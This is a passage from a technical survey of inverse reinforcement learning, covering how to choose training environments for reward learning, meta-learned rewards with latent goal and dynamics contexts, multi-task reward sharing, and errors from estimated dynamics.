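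The two-state world shows how the rule works. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the true reward and its negative, so the mean reward is zero. Rewards are discounted by 0.9, there is no entropy bonus, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. In the original environment, actions have no effect, so the regret is zero. In the second environment with β = 0.05, where one action in state 0 slightly changes the odds of the next state, the regret is about 0.06. In an environment where the action determines the next state, the regret is 4.5. The rule therefore selects the last environment, where the expert's choices differ most between the two rewards.

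Kleine Buening and colleagues combine the rule with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and call the method ED-BIRL. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw sample rewards from the posterior, given all demonstrations so far.
2. For each available environment, compute the best policy for the average of the samples.
3. Compare this policy with the best policy for each sampled reward, and average the losses.
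4. Ask the expert for demonstrations in the environment with the largest average loss.
5. Add the demonstrations to the data and update the posterior.

If the learner can design the transitions in each state separately, a form of value iteration finds an approximate solution without trying every combination. If building environments takes work, the learner can also choose from a few new candidates in each round.

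The rule does not collect demonstrations to reduce uncertainty that has no effect on regret. For example, the reward in a remote state may be completely unknown, but this does not affect regret if no good policy visits that state. Methods that only try to reduce uncertainty about the reward lack this property.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-BIRL in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and some lava squares worth −1. The learner could move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each of three layouts. The expert always headed for the nearest goal, so in a fixed maze the learner found only the goal in the top right corner. ED-BIRL chose layouts that led the expert to different goals, and after three rounds it had found all three goals and most of the lava.

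Demonstrations in three random mazes, each with obstacles on about 30% of squares, did not reveal all the goals. Random layouts can leave the nearest goal unchanged or block every goal. This comparison is only an illustration, because Kleine Buening and colleagues show example mazes, and other random draws would have given other results.

### Measuring information by curvature

ED-BIRL has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. Villin and colleagues provide one for a method that directly measures how much an environment reveals about the reward. They assume a finite list of environments, an entropy-regularised expert with a known temperature, tasks with a fixed number of steps H, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The aim is to minimise the largest transfer error across the list.

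Let V*_P(θ) be the highest total reward, including the entropy bonus, that any policy can achieve under dynamics P with feature weights θ. Its gradient is the vector of feature totals that the best policy collects. Its curvature, the matrix of second derivatives C_P(θ), therefore shows how strongly the best policy's behaviour responds to changes in the weights. If the response is strong, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights accurately. If the curvature is zero in some direction, changing the weights in that direction does not affect behaviour, so no number of demonstrations under P can reveal the component of the weights in that direction.

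For example, suppose the expert chooses once between an option worth θ and an option worth 0, at temperature 1. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert picks the first option. At θ = 0 the expert picks each option half the time and the curvature is 0.25. At θ = 4 the expert picks the first option 98% of the time and the curvature is about 0.018, so the learner needs about fourteen times as many observations to estimate θ equally well. Environments are therefore most informative when the expert faces close decisions in them.

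Information from several demonstrations adds up. After k rounds in environments P₁, …, P_k, the learner has accumulated C_k = C_P₁ + … + C_P_k. This matrix defines an ellipsoid around the estimated weights that contains the true ones with high probability. It is narrow in directions about which the learner has much information and wide in the others. The information gain of an environment P is

g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀ C_P v) / (vᵀ C_k v)

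where v ranges over the joint identifiable subspace, meaning all directions that affect behaviour in at least one environment on the list. The gain is large if P is informative about something that the learner knows little about.

Suppose the learner has accumulated 10 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. Environment A would add 2 units about the first weight, and environment B would add 0.5 units about the second. The gain is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the learner should choose B, even though A provides more information in total. Each visit to B lowers its gain, and after three visits the two gains are equal.

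Villin and colleagues also prove that the transfer error under P is at most g_k(P) times the squared radius of the ellipsoid. The learned reward is therefore least trustworthy in the environment with the largest gain, which is also where another demonstration helps most.

The learner cannot compute the exact gain because the curvature depends on the true weights. It can substitute its estimate, but early on this estimate may be poor. The method therefore has two phases:

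1. Warm-up: visit the environments in turn (round-robin), collecting one or more demonstrations in each, and then estimate the weights from all of them.
2. Active phase: compute the gain of every environment at the current estimate, request demonstrations where it is largest, re-estimate the weights and repeat.

The second phase adds little computation, since the learner has already computed the best policy for its current reward in each environment. ED-BIRL must solve many more planning problems each round, because it also needs the best policies for the alternative rewards. If going back and forth with the expert is impractical, the learner can pick all the environments in advance by calculating the gains for an agent that acts uniformly at random.

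### A guarantee that does not depend on the number of environments

After the warm-up, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the largest transfer error on the list is at most proportional to

d_U d* / (number of demonstrations)

Here d_U is the dimension of the joint identifiable subspace. The effective dimension d* equals d_U times the temperature if the dynamics are deterministic, and can be larger if they are random. The number of environments does not appear.

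The proof tracks the volume of the ellipsoid. A demonstration in an environment with gain g multiplies the determinant of C_k by at least 1 + g, which shrinks the ellipsoid. But each round adds only a limited amount of information, so after k rounds the determinant can't exceed roughly k to the power d_U. The average gain of the chosen environments therefore falls as d_U log(k)/k. Since the learner always picks an environment with nearly the largest gain, the gains of all the others must fall at least as fast, up to a constant factor.

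For round-robin selection, the bound has the number of environments in place of d_U. If only one environment in a hundred is informative, round-robin collects 99% of its demonstrations in uninformative ones. Active selection has a better guarantee only if there are more environments than identifiable directions.

The length of the warm-up still depends on the number of environments, and the theory requires a very long one. In a ten-step task with ten identifiable directions, a temperature of 1, feature vectors no longer than 1 and one demonstration per round, each round adds at most 100 units of information in any direction. For 95% confidence, the warm-up then can't end before about two million rounds. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues instead used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up. The theorem describes how the error falls in the long run, but it doesn't help in deciding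 how many demonstrations to collect.

For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound also includes the bias term mentioned earlier, which more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term is proportional to the curvature under the new dynamics in directions outside the joint identifiable subspace, times the squared norm of the largest weight vector the learner allows.

For instance, if the list contains only the original two-state world, the preference between the two states lies outside the subspace. A better selection rule cannot fix this, because the gain counts only the directions that some environment on the list can reveal. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the square of H if the new dynamics depend on uncovered directions, so it identifies the components of the error but not its likely size.

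### Ten random worlds and a hundred mazes

The experiments on randomly generated worlds from the earlier discussion of principal angles also compared ways of choosing among the ten training environments. The table again gives the worst transfer error over 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations. It covers both uniform sets of environments and uneven ones, in which some pairs were much more alike than others. The comparison also included two imitation methods: GAIL, which trains a policy in one environment with the help of a classifier, and RIME, which trains a single policy on demonstrations from several environments to make it robust.

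| Method | Uniform set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Largest information gain, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Largest information gain after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Largest regret (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Round-robin | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| GAIL | 0.266 | 0.961 |
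| RIME | 0.049 | 0.245 |

In the uniform sets, choosing environments carefully made almost no difference, and the active learner visited them about equally often. In the uneven sets, selecting by information gain without a warm-up reduced the worst error by 36% compared with round-robin, and the learner concentrated on environments that resembled many others and on the one that differed most from the rest.

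Even so, the best result in the uneven sets was about four times worse than round-robin in the uniform ones. Which environments are in the set thus seems to matter more than the order in which a learner uses them, as one would expect from the bias term. Someone who can still choose which environments to build should probably consider their diversity first.

The second experiment used sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and randomly placed walls. Three goals had random rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent could move or wait. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case error that round-robin reached after visiting every maze once, which took 100 demonstrations. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

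On balance, the warm-up hurt performance in both experiments. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need one because it already begins with environments that cover new directions. They have not proved this, so the guarantee applies only to the version with the warm-up, which performed worse.

### Whether an unsolvable maze is informative

Villin and colleagues found that their rule often selected mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that such mazes yield no information, and they consider it an advantage that their regret criterion tends to avoid them. The two groups disagree because they make different assumptions about an expert with nothing to gain.

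Suppose the expert can walk around freely but all the squares within reach are equally good. Every action is then a best action, so an expert who always takes a best action may do anything. It might walk to one corner and stay there, just as an expert who liked that corner would, so the learner can conclude very little from what it does.

An entropy-regularised expert in the same position chooses all actions with equal probability, which is evidence that no square is better than another. In the version of the two-state world where the action decides the next state, an expert who prefers state 1 takes action 1 about 71% of the time. If the learner sees 100 actions split evenly, that split is about 18,000 times as likely under indifference as under that preference. In a maze, the learner can rule out rewards on dozens of empty squares in this way. The maze becomes uninformative under this model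 too only if the walls leave the expert no room to move.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' statement therefore fits an always-optimal expert better than the noisy expert they assume when they infer rewards. That noisy expert would also act uniformly when all actions are equally good. They also measure loss differently from Villin and colleagues. They count only the reward, so no policy can lose anything among equally good squares. Villin and colleagues include the entropy bonus, so an agent that wrongly prefers some of the squares loses part of that bonus.

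With human experts, it seems safer to avoid unsolvable mazes. A person who finds every goal blocked may stop or search for a way through, and is unlikely to move in every direction with equal probability. The learner would then mistake this reaction for a preference among the empty squares.

### Other measures of information

*AMBER*, a 2024 workshop paper by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, generates new environments instead of picking them from a list. Its algorithm searches for environments that maximise the entropy of the expert's behaviour. The paper reports that the algorithm finds informative environments efficiently and improves the learned reward.

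Unpredictable behaviour suggests that an environment is informative if the unpredictability comes from the learner not knowing the reward. But behaviour may also be unpredictable because the expert is noisy, and this part of the entropy would remain even if the learner knew the reward perfectly. Expected information gain subtracts this part from the total entropy. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) used this criterion in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to request full demonstrations in small gridworlds. The criterion left less uncertainty about the reward and led to better policies, though they call their study preliminary and used only synthetic demonstrations.

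### Choosing environments to teach a known reward

A teacher who already knows the reward can choose environments more efficiently than a learner who has to guess. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* studies this problem for four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, corrections of a trajectory, and emergency stops. Each piece of feedback rules out some rewards by showing that one trajectory is at least as good as another. The teacher first lists all such constraints that any feedback in any training environment could produce. The method, called HSCOT, then works in two stages:

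1. Repeatedly add the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments offer all of them.
2. Within these environments, repeatedly add the piece of feedback that supplies the most missing constraints.

HSCOT was tested on two kinds of gridworld, each with 50 layouts. Ten layouts were held out, and the learner received feedback only from the others. Rewards learned from feedback chosen by HSCOT caused no loss in the held-out layouts of the first gridworld and almost none in those of the second. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to a clear loss in both.

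With demonstrations, random teaching covered only a small fraction of the constraints, even though it used slightly more environments than HSCOT. It used 5.2 environments on average in the first gridworld and 7.1 in the second, compared with 4.3 and 5.5 for HSCOT. HSCOT chose both the environments and the feedback within them, so the experiment does not show how much each choice contributed to the difference in coverage.

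The type of feedback affects how many environments are needed. A demonstration implies many constraints because the expert passed over an alternative at every step, whereas an emergency stop concerns only one trajectory. In the second gridworld, HSCOT needed 12 environments when emergency stops were the only feedback.

These numbers serve best as a benchmark for learners who do not know the reward. A handful of layouts can apparently provide nearly all the information that dozens provide, but a learner would have to find that handful without knowing which constraints are true. The teacher also never makes mistakes, and extending the method to noisy human feedback and continuous tasks is left for future work.

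### Larger problems

Almost all of these results concern small worlds in which the learner can list every state. Villin and colleagues also assume a finite list of environments and a reward linear in known features to prove their guarantees. They propose replacing the known features with the last hidden layer of a neural network and computing the curvature only for the weights on that layer, but have not tested this.

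For robots and other continuous tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximate method, ED-AIRL. It has no posterior over rewards, so it runs AIRL separately on the demonstrations from each environment and treats the resulting rewards as equally likely candidates. It then runs AIRL-ME on all the demonstrations together to get a best guess of the reward. The next environment is the one where a policy trained on the best guess falls furthest short, on average, of policies trained on the candidates.

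The candidate rewards are a rough substitute for a posterior. Each is learned from a single environment, so it may contain shaping terms that the pooled demonstrations have already ruled out. The learner could then collect new demonstrations to resolve a disagreement that its existing data could settle. The number of policies that ED-AIRL must train also grows with the square of the number of rounds, which in practice limits it to a few rounds or to a small sample of candidate environments per round.

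## Learning with latent context variables and meta-learned rewards

The methods described so far require each demonstration to be labeled with its environment, and they assume that every expert pursued the same reward. Large collections of demonstrations often meet neither condition. For example, a warehouse may have thousands of recordings of robot arms pushing objects, but no record of where each object was meant to go or how heavy it was. The learner may then have to infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration.

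A common solution is a latent context variable, an unobserved quantity that the learner infers from a demonstration and feeds into both the reward and the policy. The context can stand for the expert's goal, the dynamics, or both, but most of the methods below use it for the goal. This lets them learn from many tasks but does not remove the ambiguity of learning under a single dynamics.

### One reward network for many goals

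Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEMIRL, which extends AIRL to demonstrations of related tasks with different goals. It consists of three neural networks:

- The inference network q(m|τ) takes a demonstration τ and returns a probability distribution over the context m.
- The reward f(s,a,m) depends on the context as well as on the state and action.
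- The policy π(a|s,m) learns to act as an expert with that context would.

In a maze, m might encode the position the expert wants to reach. The demonstrations have no labels, so the learner has to discover what m should encode. It doesn't know how common each goal is or what the transition probabilities are, although it can run its policy in a simulator. All training tasks have the same states, actions and dynamics, and only the reward varies with m.

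### Making the reward depend on the context

Simply giving m to AIRL's classifier and policy as an extra input doesn't force the networks to use it. Suppose half of the experts walk left and half walk right. If q picks contexts at random, a policy that ignores the context and goes each way half the time matches the expert data perfectly. The classifier can then only guess, so training settles on a reward that is equal for both directions.

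To prevent this, Yu and colleagues also maximise the mutual information between the context and the trajectories that the reward leads to:

I(m; τ) = E[ log p(m|τ) − log p(m) ]

This measures how much can be learned from a trajectory about the context that produced it. It is zero if the reward does not depend on m. With two equally likely goals, it reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, when the goal can be identified from every trajectory. It is much lower for short demonstrations by noisy experts. In version A of the two-state world, experts who prefer state 1 take action 1 about 71% of the time, and those who prefer state 0 take it about 29% of the time, so a single action gives a value of only about 0.09.

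The learner cannot compute p(m|τ), the true probability of a context given a trajectory, so it uses the inference network as a substitute. The full objective therefore asks for high mutual information, trajectories that match the experts' in every context, and a q that is close to p(m|τ). When these three terms have equal weight, the unknown p(m|τ) appears once with each sign and cancels. Apart from a constant, the learner maximises

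−E[ KL( p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m) ) ] + E[ log q(m|τ) ]

Here p_E is the distribution of the experts' trajectories and p_f is the distribution that the reward f leads to. KL measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The first term is AIRL's objective, applied to each context. The second term is large when q can recover the context from a trajectory generated under that context.

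In principle the second term can distort the reward, because it favours movements that make the goal obvious even if the experts did not make them. Yu and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.1 in their experiments.

### Training and use on a new task

Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations and use q to infer a context for each demonstration.
2. Run the policy with the contexts from the first batch, keeping the context fixed during each run.
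3. Update q so that it better recovers the context of each run from the run itself.
4. Update the reward in two ways. One update raises it on runs whose context q recovers better than average and lowers it on the others. The other helps the classifier tell the policy's runs from the second batch of demonstrations.
5. Improve the policy using the classifier's output as its reward, as in AIRL.

For a new task, the learner infers a context m̂ from one demonstration and trains a new policy on the reward f(s,a,m̂). It can do this in an environment with different dynamics if it can practise there. Training took 5.4 million simulation steps in one such environment and 18 million in another, compared with 4 million and 15 million using the true reward.

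As in AIRL, the reward network in these experiments consists of a state-only reward, r(s,m), and a shaping term, but here both also depend on the context. The supporting proof assumes deterministic dynamics.

### A moved barrier and a disabled ant

Yu and colleagues borrowed two tests of changed dynamics from Fu and colleagues. In the first, a point moves around a barrier to reach a goal. The learner trained on 100 goal positions with the barrier on the left, then saw one demonstration for a new goal. The researchers then moved the barrier to the right, so the demonstrated route no longer worked. In the second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" walks forwards or backwards. After the demonstration, the researchers shortened and disabled its two front legs, so it had to find a different gait.

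The table shows average returns in the changed environments (higher is better). "Imitation with context" is a policy that copies the experts' actions given the inferred context.

| Method | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
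| Imitation with context | −28.6 | −27.9 |

PEMIRL's reward closed about 85% of the gap between AIRL and the expert in the maze task and 56% in the ant task. These 2019 scores are weak evidence of what current methods could achieve, but the pattern is still informative.

AIRL is a weak comparison here. It had no context variable, so it learned an average over all the goals, and its policy already did badly in the original maze (−18.2, against −7.4 for PEMIRL). Comparing PEMIRL with its own original policy is more useful, because both use the same inferred goal. Retraining on the learned reward raised the return from −28.9 to −9.0, so the reward carried over to the new maze much better than the policy did. Learning a reward brought no such benefit when the dynamics stayed the same, since imitation with context scored −6.7 in the original maze, slightly better than PEMIRL.

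All the training demonstrations came from one transition law, so these results are not evidence for pooling over dynamics. Adding goals does not replace adding environments, because each goal has its own reward with its own undetermined shaping term. With 100 goals and ten states, there are 1,000 free numbers instead of ten. PEMIRL therefore has to rely on restricting r to the state, just as AIRL does with a single goal. The ant test also had only two tasks, moving forwards and backwards, so the learner had probably seen both goals during training.

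An appendix tests a maze with random moves, but again with only one transition law. The maze measures 60 by 100 cm, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm shifts the point at every step. After the barrier moved, PEMIRL's reward led to a return of −17.4, against −30.6 for imitation with context. Without noise, the appendix reports −14.1 for PEMIRL instead of the −9.0 in the main results, and does not explain the difference. Mild noise therefore seems to reduce performance only modestly, even though the proof excludes it.

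Results in the same appendix confirm that the mutual-information term is needed. Without it, the return fell from −14.1 to −39.2, which is worse than copying the old policy. The number of context dimensions mattered less, with returns ranging from −10.6 with one dimension to −15.4 with five.

### A context for the dynamics

A context can also represent the dynamics. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) studied agents that face many versions of one task, such as swinging bats of different weights. The reward is the same in every version, but the transition probabilities depend on a hidden parameter that takes a new value at the start of each version and then stays fixed. The agent knows the reward, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

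Their model describes the change in the state after an action as a weighted sum:

change in s = Σₖ wₖ bₖ(s,a) + noise

All versions share the functions bₖ, which the agent learns from a large batch of earlier data. Only the weights wₖ differ between versions, so a few transitions are enough to estimate them. One experiment used a double pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. The model was trained on eight combinations of masses and tested on sixteen. The agent came close to the best achievable performance within five episodes, while an agent that started from one average model needed fifteen.

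A learner could infer a dynamics context from demonstrations in the same way, without knowing what the expert wants. Write z for this context and m for the goal. The probability of a demonstration is then

P(τ|m,z) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ; m,z) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ; z)

The goal affects only the expert's choice of actions, whereas the dynamics also affect which states follow. The learner can therefore estimate z from the transitions and then, given z, estimate m from the actions. In the two-state world, for example, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, whatever the expert does. After ten transitions, the likelihood of the correct environment is typically about 240 times that of the other, even though the expert acts identically in both.

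Both steps are necessary because an expert who likes state 1 in version A takes the same actions as an expert who likes state 0 in version B, where the controls are swapped. These experts cannot be distinguished by their actions alone, but a single transition identifies the version, and the preference can then be inferred from the actions.

If all experts share one reward and only the environment labels are missing, the learner can often infer the labels from the transitions. It computes how probable each demonstration's transitions are under each candidate environment, then proceeds as with labelled data. But a demonstration shows the dynamics only where the expert goes. A driver who detours around a flooded road leaves no transitions from that road, so the learner may conclude that the driver prefers the longer route.

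Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *SMILe*, tested whether one demonstration can provide enough information about the dynamics. They randomised the physical parameters of a simulated two-legged walker to create 50 training and 25 test environments. A separate expert provided 32 demonstrations in each training environment. The method resembles AIRL with a context, except that an encoder trained together with the classifier produces the context. The classifier gets no description of the environment, so any information about the dynamics must come from the demonstration.

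Given one demonstration in a test environment, the resulting policy had an average return of 3,107, compared with 1,290 for a policy that imitated actions using the same kind of context. It scored 0.71 on a scale where 0 is a policy trained only on the unmodified walker and 1 is an expert trained for that environment. A version given only the experts' states, without their actions, did about as well.

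This shows that a learner can use demonstrations from many transition laws and recognise a new one from an example. But Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues tested only the policy. They did not use the learned reward to train a new policy under dynamics different from those in the demonstration. Their classifier also has no separate shaping term, so its reward could depend on the dynamics it was learned under without reducing performance in this test.

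### When goals and dynamics vary together

Learning both contexts is harder when the data contain too few combinations of them. Suppose all demonstrations from version A come from experts who like state 1, and all those from version B come from experts who like state 0. All of the experts take action 1 about 71% of the time. The learner can tell the versions apart from the transitions, but it can explain the behaviour either by different favourite states or by a shared liking for action 1. These explanations predict different behaviour for an expert from A placed in B, and none of the demonstrations shows which is correct.

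If each goal appears under only one dynamics, its reward must be learned from a single environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition for transfer to arbitrary dynamics then applies to each goal separately, so each goal needs demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments. Known structure linking the goals' rewards could relax this requirement.

Even a complete set of combinations may not be enough if the learner doesn't know which demonstrations share a goal. Suppose that in both versions half of the experts like state 1 and half like state 0. In each version, half of the experts then take action 1 about 71% of the time and the other half about 29%. The data would be exactly the same if half of the experts liked action 1 and half liked action 0. The learner could tell these two cases apart if it knew which demonstrations came from the same expert. Unequal proportions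 would also help. If 80% of experts like state 1 in both versions, most will favour action 1 in A and action 0 in B, which a fixed mix of action preferences cannot explain.

In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) used separate contexts for dynamics and reward, but their agents observed the rewards as numbers instead of inferring them from behaviour, which makes the reward context much easier to estimate. In one experiment, an agent balanced a pole whose tip had to reach a target position. When the researchers suddenly moved the target, only the corresponding part of the context changed.

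The main experiment by Perez and colleagues used an ant with one of four legs disabled and a required walking direction. The agents trained on 12 of the 28 combinations of disabled leg and direction, and were then tested on five of the others. Agents with separate contexts did no better on these five than agents with one joint context of the same total size, but they did better when the required direction was entirely new. Perez and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with the number of factors, since three factors with ten values each have 1,000 combinations but only 30 separate values to learn. They had to specify in advance which factors vary, and left discovering them to future work.

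Most work on learning from demonstrations has considered only one context. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) lets tasks differ in dynamics, reward and starting state, and allows a context to include anything from a robot's mass to the location of its goal. But a single variable represents all of these differences, so the method does not separate the expert's reward from the environment's dynamics. Unlike a hidden-parameter model, the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assumes that the dynamics are known and fixed, while the expert's reward is hidden and can change from one step to the next.

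*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends PEMIRL to very large populations, in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the population as a whole. The context again represents the reward. However, the population's behaviour depends on the reward that all the agents pursue, and it also affects the transitions. Each reward therefore has its own effective dynamics, which makes the reward and the dynamics hard to separate.

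Among these methods, *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) comes closest to learning both from demonstrations. It uses one encoder for the dynamics and another for the goal. Both rely on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to inputs that should match and different ones to inputs that should not. Separate training objectives encourage the dynamics encoder to ignore the goal and the goal encoder to ignore the dynamics. In continuous control tasks and a simulated robotics task, the learned rewards transferred to combinations of dynamics and goal that were absent from training, and the method outperformed earlier ones. It still needed a limited amount of supervision in the target.

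Separating the representations is not enough to identify the reward. Even if an encoder captures the goal perfectly, the reward for that goal could still contain a shaping term that fits only the training dynamics. To rule this out, the data must include suitable combinations of goals and dynamics, however the encoders work.

### Learning a good starting point

Instead of inferring a context, a learner can adjust the reward's parameters to each new task by gradient descent. Meta-learning then means finding starting parameters from which a few demonstrations and a few steps are enough. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this as follows:

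1. Take the current starting parameters θ and a few demonstrations of one training task.
2. Take a gradient step that makes these demonstrations more likely: φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ), where L is the negative log-likelihood and α the step size.
3. Measure how well the adjusted parameters φ explain other demonstrations of the same task.
4. Change θ to improve this result, and repeat with other tasks.

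This objective differs from finding one reward that suits all tasks on average. The learner needs to know the dynamics because computing the gradient requires planning, and step 4 requires differentiating through that gradient computation.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where the reward network receives first-person images labelled by type of object. In some tasks the agent had to go to an object or room, and in others it also had to carry an object somewhere. With five demonstrations of each new task, the agent succeeded in 77.3% of tasks in familiar houses, against 65.4% when it learned each reward from scratch. In unfamiliar houses the figures were 82.6% and 76.5%. The new method's totals are probably too high. In familiar houses it succeeded in 52.3% of carrying tasks and 90.7% of navigation tasks, which should give a total of about 72% if the mix of tasks was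 the same as for the other methods. The same calculation gives about 80% for unfamiliar houses.

Starting from parameters trained on the average of all tasks worked worse than learning from scratch, scoring 60.8% in familiar houses. Pooling demonstrations with different goals into one reward can therefore hurt performance, even when the learner adjusts that reward afterwards.

Xu and colleagues compare the learned starting point to a prior over rewards, which makes the method similar to hierarchical Bayesian models. A prior helps the learner choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, but new demonstrations cannot correct the prior where they carry no information. If the reward is a table of numbers, adding a shaping term leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the gradient has no component in the shaping direction. The adjusted reward therefore keeps the shaping component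 of its starting point, apart from chance variation in the demonstrations.

The shaping component will be right only if the training tasks contained evidence about it. One way to provide that evidence is to take the demonstrations for step 2 from one environment and those for step 3 from another with different dynamics. A starting point with the wrong shaping component would then predict the step 3 demonstrations badly, and training would correct it.

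*Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (Wang, Li and Chan, 2021) uses a simpler procedure called Reptile. The learner runs several ordinary AIRL updates on each training task, then moves the starting parameters partway towards the average result. Reptile is used for both the reward and the policy, and it avoids differentiating through the updates.

Their tasks are styles of driving in a lane-change simulator. The learner trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving, where about ten demonstrations were enough for good performance. The distance between the agent's and the expert's distributions of top speeds was 0.08, compared with 0.18 for ordinary pre-training and 0.27 for learning from scratch. But two training styles and one test style are little evidence of how the method handles other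 drivers. The reward can also depend on the action, and the test did not change the dynamics, so there is no evidence that the reward would transfer to a different car or road surface.

The table compares the data used by the context-based and gradient-based methods.

| Work | What differed between training tasks | Number of training tasks | Demonstrations of a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Goal | 100 (2 for the ant) | 1 |
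| Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, walker | Dynamics | 50 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, houses | Goal and house | 1,004 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Driving style | 2 | About 10 |

### Many rewards under one dynamics

Sometimes the learner knows who produced each demonstration, but each person visits only a small part of the state space. On a video platform, for instance, a user who is never offered documentaries provides no direct evidence of whether they would watch them. If the platform changes its recommendations, it needs to predict the user's behaviour in states they have not encountered.

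*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fills such gaps with data from other users. It assumes that a few shared functions can describe everyone's behaviour. For user i, the log-odds of each action against a fixed reference action are

log( πᵢ(a|s) / πᵢ(a₀|s) ) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φⱼ(s,a)

The k functions φⱼ are the same for all users, but each user has their own weights Wᵢⱼ. If a user's choices among comedies and dramas look like an even mixture of two other people's, the method predicts the same mixture for documentaries, provided that other users have revealed how the shared functions behave there. This requires, at a minimum, that the weights of the users who visit a state vary in all k directions, so even a thousand visits by people with identical tastes would not be enough.

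Because all users act under the same dynamics, the method has to rule out potential shaping by assumption. It uses the same normalisation as Hao and colleagues, which assumes that the average reward in each state under some chosen policy is known. It also requires this average to be the same for all users.

If the assumed average is wrong, the reward can fit the demonstrations and still fail to transfer. In version A, assuming that the two actions' rewards average to zero makes the learner reward action 1 instead of state 1, the same error as with the centroid. Assuming the same average for all tasks also excludes the kind of reward that PEMIRL learns. A reward that depends only on the state and the goal equals its own average over actions, so all tasks would have the same reward. The normalisation is more plausible for a recommender system, where ignoring every recommendation may be worth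 nothing to any user.

With 128 tasks and 500 decisions per task, the researchers checked the learned rewards in states that a given agent had not visited but others had. The correlations with the normalised true rewards were 0.53 for navigation, 0.88 for driving and 0.78 for recommendations, against 0.39, 0.74 and 0.18 for a method that used the same normalisation but fitted each task separately. The slowest part of the computation depends on the number of shared functions rather than the number of tasks. Sixteen times as many tasks took only about 1.8 times as long. Part of this speed comes from an approximation that the theoretical guarantees don't cover, although it had little effect on accuracy in a direct comparison.

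The experiments tested transfer only in the recommendation environment, where simulated users grow tired of topics they see often. The target environment increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre, which pushed users into states they had rarely or never visited. For every additional 10 percentage points of time in unvisited states, the return from separately fitted rewards fell by about 17 points, while the return from the pooled rewards showed no clear change. The target dynamics were known exactly, and the method has not yet been tested on real users.

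## When the pooling assumptions fail

Pooling assumes that the experts all pursue the same reward and understand the dynamics of their environments, and that the learner knows these dynamics and the form of the experts' noise. Real demonstrations will probably violate each assumption to some degree. A violation does the most harm when it affects some environments more than others, because the learner treats differences in behaviour between environments as evidence about the reward.

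### Estimated dynamics

Errors in the estimated dynamics can mislead the rank test, so Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in the spectral norm, which is the most that the error can stretch a vector of length one. The learner builds the matrix M for two environments from its estimates and computes the singular values. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant. If σ is the second smallest, the true environments satisfy the rank condition whenever

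σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

The right side is the most that the estimation errors can change any singular value of M, so a larger σ can't be due to these errors alone. (The theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but M is generally not square, and the proof uses singular values.)

In the two-state world, σ is about 0.092 when β = 0.5 and 0.007 when β = 0.05. The right side is 1.8ε, so ε must be below 0.051 when β = 0.5 and below 0.004 when β = 0.05. If all the estimated probabilities are off by the same amount, that amount can be at most about 0.026 or 0.002, respectively. Reducing the standard error of each probability to these levels takes roughly 290 transitions per state and action at β = 0.5 and 47,000 at β = 0.05.

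Rolland and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², whereas an earlier result would have implied 1/ε⁴. Their proof assumes equally many samples from every state for each action. A simulator can provide these, but demonstrations usually can't, because experts rarely take bad actions. The reward may still be identifiable from environments that fall short of the margin, so the learner can either collect more transitions or look for environments that differ more.

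Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, use the expert's choices to fill gaps in the transition data. If an expert takes a long detour around a forest, for example, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if the demonstrations contain hardly any steps through it. The method chooses the reward and the dynamics together to maximise

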